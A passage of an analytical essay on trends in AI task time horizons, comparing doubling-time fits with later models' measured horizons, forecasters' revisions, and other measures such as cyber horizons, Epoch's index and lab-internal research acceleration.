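Longer tasks will help only if difficulty keeps rising with human time at the rate seen so far, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will. Beyond 30 hours, the curve of difficulty against human time could be flat again or unusually steep, and a check that assumes a straight line would not detect the change. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons would rise quickly through that range, and the chart would show an acceleration with little extra gain in ability.

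## Forecasts checked against later models

Extending a fitted line gives an expected horizon for any later date, so each doubling time can be checked against models released after the fit. After one year, the horizon forecast with a doubling time of 89 days is nearly five times as long as the one forecast with 196 days. A gap that large should be visible in the next few record horizons.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

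Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour, on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. If the horizon doubles every d days, the projected horizon on the later date is 2^(346/d) hours. METR's January 2026 fits give 3.4 hours with the trend since 2019 (d = 196.5), 6.3 hours with the trend since 2023 (d = 130.8) and 15 hours with the trend since 2024 (d = 88.6).

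METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 196-day projection falls outside this interval, and the other two fall inside it. Growing from one hour to 5.3 hours takes 2.4 doublings, and growing from one hour to 66 hours takes 6.0, so any doubling time between 57 and 144 days is consistent with the measurement.

The result depends on the starting model. The table repeats the calculation for five models, using their TH1.1 horizons.

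| Starting model | Days before Opus 4.6 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days | Doubling times the interval excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (5 min) | 633 | 0.8 h | 2.4 h | 11.8 h | 196 and 131 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 min) | 346 | 3.4 h | 6.3 h | 15 h | 196 days |
| o3 (121 min) | 295 | 5.7 h | 9.6 h | 20 h | none |
| GPT-5 (214 min) | 182 | 6.8 h | 9.4 h | 15 h | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (320 min) | 73 | 6.9 h | 7.9 h | 9.4 h | none |

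The slower trends look worst when projected from GPT-4o because its horizon came at the end of the flat stretch. That horizon also lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. When the projection starts from o3, even the old seven-month trend passes the check. The calculation also treats each starting horizon as exact. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were 94 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's interval stayed the same, the 196-day projection would pass too.

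METR fitted the January trends to models up to Claude Opus 4.5, so this test reuses most of the data behind them. The rates that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 allow a fairer test, because almost all the models in between came out later. Projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 3.1 hours at their long-run rate (doubling every 212 days), 3.5 hours at their rate since 2023 (191 days) and 10 hours at their rate for 2024 models (104 days). The fastest rate came closest, though they had little confidence in it. Their later version lengthened that doubling time to 143 days, which gives 5.3 hours, at the very bottom of the interval.

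Other estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fit a different trend. The estimate from private tasks alone was 7 hours 11 minutes, which is closer to the 131-day trend's projection of 6.3 hours than to the 15-hour projection. The result for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depends on which estimate is used. It came out about 487 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for that date the three January trends project horizons of 5.6, 13 and 45 hours. Its 11.3-hour estimate fits the middle trend, while its 71-hour estimate is above the fastest one.

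### The one-month forecast of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the target for their forecast. They cite Richard Ngo, who has written on how to define artificial general intelligence. He argues that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month would exceed humans at writing large applications and founding startups. New employees also start to produce value after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up context as a new hire does.

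The paper gives two ranges for when the long-run trend reaches a horizon of 167 hours. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031, and the discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The discussion also gives a date "as soon as early 2027" if the 2024–2025 trend continues. That date fits the first version's doubling time of 104 days, which takes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to 167 hours in April 2027. With the revised doubling time of 143 days, starting from o3's 110 minutes, the horizon reaches 167 hours in November 2027.

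None of these dates has arrived, but the forecast's trend can already be checked against newer models. If the horizon doubled every 207 days and reached the forecast's target in mid-2029, the central estimate, it would have been about 2.6 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The measured horizon was more than four times as long, and the lower end of its interval was twice as long. The forecast was therefore too slow over its first eleven months.

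The next table shows when AI would reach a one-month horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's release. It first uses METR's estimate of that model's horizon, then the lowest value in the estimate's interval.

| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 5.3 hours | October 2028 | November 2027 | April 2027 |

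Even if growth immediately returned to the old pace, the one-month horizon would arrive in 2028, toward the early end of the paper's range or before it. A shared error in the human times would shift every date. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for such an error, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slowest rate and three and a half months at the fastest.

Kwa and colleagues warned that real forecasts would have larger errors than their extrapolation. They thought automating AI research was more likely to speed up the trend than slow it, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it.

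### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra publishes and later scores her predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). On 14 January 2026, she forecast there that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but probably around 40 hours.

She started from Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the 2019 to 2025 pace from there gave slightly under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Two weeks later METR published its TH1.1 fits. From the same starting point, the 131-day trend gives about 41 hours by 31 December 2026, close to her 80th percentile, and the 89-day trend gives about 112 hours.

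By 5 March Cotra had abandoned the forecast, and she guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon more than twice as long. Of the 19 software tasks in the task set that were estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by its end.

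Her other reason concerned the unit of measurement, which is hours of work by a single person. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split into smaller pieces. If AI agents could do the splitting themselves, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and its horizon could rise very quickly. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

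Her January forecast may well prove too low, but the TH1.1 chart cannot show whether it is, because her median is above the chart's 16-hour limit. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), she judged that AI was reaching her other milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had picked those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. A year earlier, she had erred in the other direction, overestimating 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast.

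In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked its panel how long the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The panel expected about 3.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so the forecast implies 1.5 doublings in eleven months, or one about every 213 days, which is almost exactly the long-run rate from March 2025.

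Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, achieving nine tenths of the growth the panel forecast with more than seven months left. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, which would already exceed the forecast. Even on the lower figure, the forecast will prove too low unless later models improve little on this one.

Some fast forecasts failed as well. In mid-2025 the blogger jamesoofou (2025) predicted that within twelve months AI would do programming tasks that take skilled humans 64 hours. Starting from o3's horizon of about an hour and a half, that required a doubling about every 67 days, faster than any of METR's fits. By June 2026 only the higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR does not consider robust, reached 64 hours.

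### Why the AI Futures Project shortened its doubling time

Another failed prediction came from the early forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In a LessWrong thread that tdo (2025) started in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes in November 2025. Mythos Preview reached three to four hours the following spring, several months later than forecast.

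Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, had assumed a current doubling time of 5.5 months in their later forecasting model. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They gave three reasons: the trend was faster on TH1.1 than on TH1; Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024; and they had analysed the existing data further.

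The first reason, that older models were re-measured on a revised task set, could account for nearly all of the change. Their old figure of 167 days is close to METR's doubling time since 2023 on TH1, which was 165 days. Their new figures of 122 and 137 days are on either side of METR's 131 days on TH1.1. The update does not divide the change among the three reasons. The new models then confirmed that the trend had continued, which is weaker evidence than a forecast made before their release would have been.

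The shorter doubling time helped bring forward their forecast of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's moved partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he lowered the 80% horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one.

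In August, the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how far growth will outpace a straight line as computing power and algorithms improve. Kwa had pointed out in a METR note that the group's modeling assumption about this could move the automated coder's arrival anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The revised model also uses revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, giving the most weight to the speed-up. The forecast timelines became only slightly shorter.

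### Forecasters who kept the seven-month trend

Kwa considers the long-run slope the paper's main result and stands by its extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030. But he writes in his note that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which means they doubled about every 106 days. A seven-month doubling time would have given growth of about 2.4 times.

The two positions are compatible if the recent growth is a temporary burst. The disagreement is then about how long the burst will last, and a few more months of data cannot settle that.

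The same dispute arose over a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that put the probability of Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. A critic objected to the post's doubling time of about seven months and proposed 3.45 months instead. OpenAI and Google had achieved gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. The critic took these results as evidence that the 80% horizon of public models would exceed 90 minutes by December 2025. The 3.45-month trend projected 98 minutes.

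That forecast looked badly wrong against Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon of 27 minutes, but much closer within six months. The same trend projects to about four and a half hours in May 2026, not far above Mythos Preview's three to four hours.

The post's author replied that he expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months over the next year or two, and thought a somewhat shorter one quite likely. He also pointed out that Anthropic's timeline required doublings in less than a month. Both doubling times in the dispute were much longer than that, so the choice between them had little effect on the 6%.

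In other cases, the forecasts covered different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades, and a 90% horizon of hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Cotra's figure of 100 hours is for METR's less precisely specified tasks, and she believed that agents had already passed 100 hours on the best-specified ones.

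Naam compares the forecasts with work inside AI companies. By his figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. He grants that part of the gap was expected, because METR's contractors lack the context of an expert in the field and can take up to ten times as long as an expert.

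This is good evidence against reading a projected horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence about the slope on METR's tasks, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and the comparison uses estimated rather than measured horizons.

### Why a few successes are weak evidence

Forecasts from the faster trends have been more accurate since March 2025, but their successes overlap. The horizon doubled about 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, and 2.4 of those doublings had already happened by Claude Opus 4.5, so counting both Opus models as successes counts two thirds of the growth twice. Neighbouring models also tend to share errors, so one upward error can inflate several record horizons in a row.

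Starting from the previous record avoids the double counting, but it puts the projections so close together that they are hard to test. From Claude Opus 4.5, the trends with doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days project 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The longest projection is only 1.4 times the shortest, while the top of the measured interval is more than 12 times the bottom. The 89-day and 131-day projections take about nine months to differ by a factor of two, and the 131-day and 196-day projections take about thirteen.

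By then, the tasks may be too easy to measure the leading models well. TH1.1 cut the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week later, and the top of its interval was 5.5 times its estimate. Near the limit of the task set, the interval widens mostly upwards, so a measurement can rule out slow growth but rarely fast growth. Even if the time horizon had doubled every 43 days since GPT-5, it would have been within Claude Opus 4.6's interval.

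Cotra and the AI Futures Project both revised their forecasts towards faster growth partly because of Claude Opus 4.6, so their agreement reflects one uncertain measurement and is also not independent confirmation. Kinniment and colleagues report a 110-day doubling time using longer tasks, but their fit also includes TH1.1 results. A cleaner test would fix a trend and a starting model now, then compare the projection with the TH2 horizons of models not yet released.

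## Other measures of progress and the part played by reasoning models

METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks. If AI models in general began to improve faster in 2024, their results on other kinds of work should show it. The UK AI Security Institute, Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI all keep records that can help check this, but only Epoch's test scores go back far enough to compare progress before and after 2024.

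### Cyber tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures horizons much as METR does, but on hacking tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It fits its trend to the 80% horizons of the leading models.

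In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, a figure the UK government repeated when it announced the institute's first trends report. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the change as an acceleration.

Growth during those three months can hardly explain the whole change in the estimated doubling time. If both estimates covered the period since late 2024, the horizon would have doubled about 1.6 times by November 2025 at the eight-month rate, and about 3.4 times by February 2026 at the 4.7-month rate. It would have had to double about every seven weeks in between, faster than in any of METR's fits. The two estimates therefore probably cover different dates, models or tasks. AISI notes that its older estimates used even fewer models.

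The February figure is fairly steady when any one model is left out, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. By comparison, leaving GPT-4o out of the TH1.1 fit since 2024 lengthened that doubling time from 90 days to 120. But leaving out models doesn't test how the choice of tasks affects the figure. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human completion times for those six.

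AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so the limit probably makes growth look slower.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the version AISI first tested, so a model's place on the chart can change without a new release.

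For comparison, AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onward doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. The two organisations tested many of the same models on different tasks, which makes it less likely that METR's recent pace is specific to its own tasks. But both fits start in late 2024, so they can't show whether growth was slower before then.

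### Epoch's index and three narrower measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. In a short analysis titled *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch placed a break in the trend at April 2024 and found that the top score had risen about 90% faster since then, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

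Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb for converting the index into horizons, in which about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. By that rule, 8 points a year means doubling every 231 days and 15 points a year means doubling every 122 days, close to METR's old and new rates. The rule comes from METR's own results, so the converted rates were likely to be close to METR's. The index's 90% speed-up does not depend on the rule, though, and it matches the speed-up in the TH1 break test at GPT-4o, where the doubling time fell from 214 days to 113.

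Epoch AI used the index again in its April 2026 comparison of trend shapes, along with METR's horizons and two measures it built itself. One of these, a mathematics measure, combines tests ranging from hard school problems to FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. Progress on the index and the mathematics measure sped up, as it did on METR's horizons, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models again fit the data best. On all three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

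Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up. This measure comes from WeirdML, a benchmark where a model writes code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted those results best. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which is little data for detecting a break.

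Epoch checked whether a faster release schedule could have produced the speed-up. When companies release models more often, a chart of record-setting models gains more points, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held both when Epoch used only the main numbered releases of three companies and when it interpolated values for every day between records.

A bigger limitation is that the three measures showing faster progress cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore easily use reinforcement learning. They are evidence of a real change in those fields in 2024, but Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

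### Unreleased models at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

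This figure and Epoch's 90% both describe a near doubling of the pace, but at different times. METR compares the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period almost entirely after Epoch's break, so if both figures are right, growth has sped up twice.

If horizons had sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would have fallen to about 69 days, or between 47 and 87 days using the ends of the interval. METR's November 2026 fit gave 110 days. The two results do not conflict, because METR's fit covers public models and probably averages over a longer period.

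METR's estimate includes three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. As in METR's horizon fits, individual models can affect the result. According to the blogger thezvi, the public models alone could also fit a pattern in which Anthropic's scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

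Anthropic's pace also differs from that of the frontier. Naam argues that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and OpenAI's results are consistent with this. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is a speed-up of about 17%, far below Anthropic's, although the two figures cover overlapping periods and different versions of the index.

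When METR relies on judgement, it gives a wider range and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

### OpenAI's records of its own research tasks

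OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses records of work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents, rather than a fixed test. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

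*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel, extends the figures to October. These figures count tasks that agents completed on their own, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

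One comparison in the table is evidence against the slow growth that Naam found between June and October, and it doesn't assume any curve. Agents in October succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, while agents in March succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long. The length of task that agents complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least about as fast as METR's long-run trend.

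Estimates for other success rates require a curve. Those in the next table come from placing the two groups at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two results for each month.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Days to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 13.8 hours | 94 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 153 |
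| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 572 |

At an 80% success rate, growth was as slow as Naam says. The October value matches his 16 minutes, although he adjusted OpenAI's data and this calculation uses the data unadjusted. At 50%, the success rate METR uses for its headline trend, the doubling time is 153 days, between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2019.

The contrast arises because the October curve is shallower than the March one. If both months had the same steepness, every success rate would give the same doubling time, somewhere between 84 and 127 days. Two groups of tasks are too few to establish how the steepness changed, and the 80% row extrapolates from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. Success rates on tasks that take under an hour would test Naam's claim better.

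Changes in the work that researchers delegate also make progress harder to measure. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models, so average success would rise if researchers delegated more of the easy jobs, even if the models did not improve. However, this could explain the whole 23-point gain on tasks of two to four hours only if over 40% of the tasks had moved from the hardest kind to the easiest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement.

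Security rules may have had the opposite effect during Naam's period. In August OpenAI confined its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it had dangerous hacking ability. If researchers therefore used weaker models for everyday work, the success rates understate how fast the best models improved.

On these assumptions, Naam's claim about slow growth holds at 80% success but not at 50%. The records begin in 2026, so they cannot show whether growth changed in 2024.

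### Which models came first

The proposed dates for the 2024 change are the spring, when fitted breaks appear in both the METR horizons and Epoch's index; June, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and September, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Only the September date marks the arrival of reasoning models. The METR data contain too few models to date a break to within a few months.

A fitted break can also come before the release of the model that caused it. When two lines have to meet, they cross somewhere between the last model on the old line and the first on the new one. If the first new model lies well above the old line, the crossing moves earlier. A break in April is therefore compatible with a change that users first saw in June, and perhaps in September.

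The order in which models improved is more informative. The table uses guyko81's whole-curve horizons.

| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) | Doublings since the previous row | Reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 3.2 | | No |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6.9 | 1.1 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12.1 | 0.8 | No |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
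| o1 | December 2024 | 35.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51.6 | 0.5 | Optional |

On this measure, the horizon doubled four times between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost half of that growth came before o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot have started it. METR's 50% horizons grew less early on, by only about a third of a doubling between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. The first three models are also in or near the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found.

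A broader change in training could explain both parts of this pattern. Epoch notes that, within a few months of each other, developers began using more reinforcement learning after the initial training, models began to produce long chains of reasoning, and companies began using more computing power on each answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have benefited from the additional reinforcement learning without the other two changes. For this reason, Epoch calls its split between reasoning and other models imperfect.

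### Reasoning and the underlying model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers usually measure its predictions by the loss, also called log-perplexity, which falls as they improve. If pretraining had caused the faster growth in task horizons in 2024 and 2025, the loss should have fallen faster in those years.

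OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, nearly two years too late to explain the change in task horizons. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out data from the company's code. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness what a model learns in pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the scores, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

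Much of the earlier fall also came before the change. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That drop of 0.08 is nearly as large as the fitted line's fall over the whole period to early 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning. METR's horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which covers much of that period.

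This is good evidence about the source of OpenAI's gains, though the flat part of the curve is less certain. OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, and the researcher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a score per token could understate the improvement unless OpenAI corrected for the change. Other companies may have made larger pretraining gains in those years.

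A more direct test is to stop models from reasoning at length. A June 2026 preprint did this and found much slower growth. When the test included agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools, the no-reasoning horizon doubled every 319 days (interval 155 to 612). That is growth by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.5 to 5.1). The doubling-time interval includes METR's long-run figure of 196 days but not its figures of 131 and 89 days.

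The result suggests that much of the recent growth depends on models being able to reason before they act. But a slow average over the whole period does not show when horizons with reasoning began to rise faster. The interval is also too wide to show whether growth without reasoning was slower than METR's old trend or the same.

The test also does not show what would have happened if reasoning models had never existed. Developers trained the newest models to rely on long reasoning, so preventing it may handicap them more than older models. Without that line of research, companies would probably have spent the money and computing power on something else, such as larger pretraining runs. The test could also overstate progress without reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools and recover from mistakes, and if the model keeps those skills when it cannot reason at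 length, the no-reasoning horizon still includes part of the gain from the new training.

### Why growth may have sped up

Three explanations for the faster growth lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation | What should happen to the doubling time |
|---|---|
| A one-time gain from scaling up reinforcement learning | It lengthens towards the old six to seven months |
| Faster growth in spending | It stays short while spending grows quickly, then lengthens |
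| AI speeding up AI research | It keeps getting shorter |

Kwa and colleagues had suggested the one-time gain. Reinforcement learning was at first a small part of training costs, so developers could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it uses a large share of their computing power, they can increase it only as fast as their whole budget grows.

Two years of doubling every 110 days instead of every 196 adds about 2.9 doublings. When growth slowed to its old pace, the horizon would stay about seven and a half times as long as the old trend implied, a lead equal to about 19 months of growth at that pace. A forecast that restarted the old slope from the latest model would be roughly right, while one that extended the fast slope would become steadily worse.

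There are some signs of a slowdown since 2024 but none of a return to the old pace. The TH1.1 fit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 109 days, compared with 91 days for the fit starting from GPT-4o. However, AISI's cyber results point towards faster growth in 2026. OpenAI's loss also began to fall quickly in February 2026, so improvements in pretraining could have replaced fading gains from reinforcement learning. If so, horizons alone would not show that the gains from reinforcement learning were fading.

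Spending is harder to assess because it covers several inputs. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause it. Both can be right, because a company also spends money on staff, experiments before the main training run, and running the AI agents that its researchers use.

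The revenue that helps pay for these inputs has grown faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. He attributes much of this acceleration to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Todd thought it too early to say whether the total would keep growing that fast.

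If spending is the cause, the horizon should respond to changes in budgets, perhaps after a delay while companies build data centres and train new models. A forecaster would then need to predict investment as well as extend the trend line. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

If better models help researchers build the next models sooner, the doubling time shrinks with each round. Extending a straight line on METR's chart would then underestimate growth. METR judges that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up as of October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

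METR's public evidence for this relies partly on staff estimates. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls such answers hard to interpret. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

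Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion, which others at METR dispute. The assumption about value is weak, because AI may write longer code, or code that nobody would otherwise have thought worth writing.

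AI-driven research cannot easily explain why task horizons began to rise faster in 2024. According to OpenAI's September post, the median researcher was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than the company's research staff. By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, but there was no use on that scale in 2024.

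Reinforcement learning and reasoning best fit the evidence for 2024 and 2025, while AI assistance could matter from late 2025 onward, alongside spending and better pretraining. The slope is a poor guide to the cause because the doubling time could stay near 110 days for a year or more even if gains from reinforcement learning fade while AI assistance grows.

Anthropic's unreleased models could provide an early test of the feedback explanation. If the explanation is right, these models or their successors should have horizons well above the line through earlier public models, assuming they become public and METR can measure them with TH2. Horizons on that line would suggest that the gains in Anthropic's index do not carry over to longer tasks, or that Anthropic was mostly catching up.
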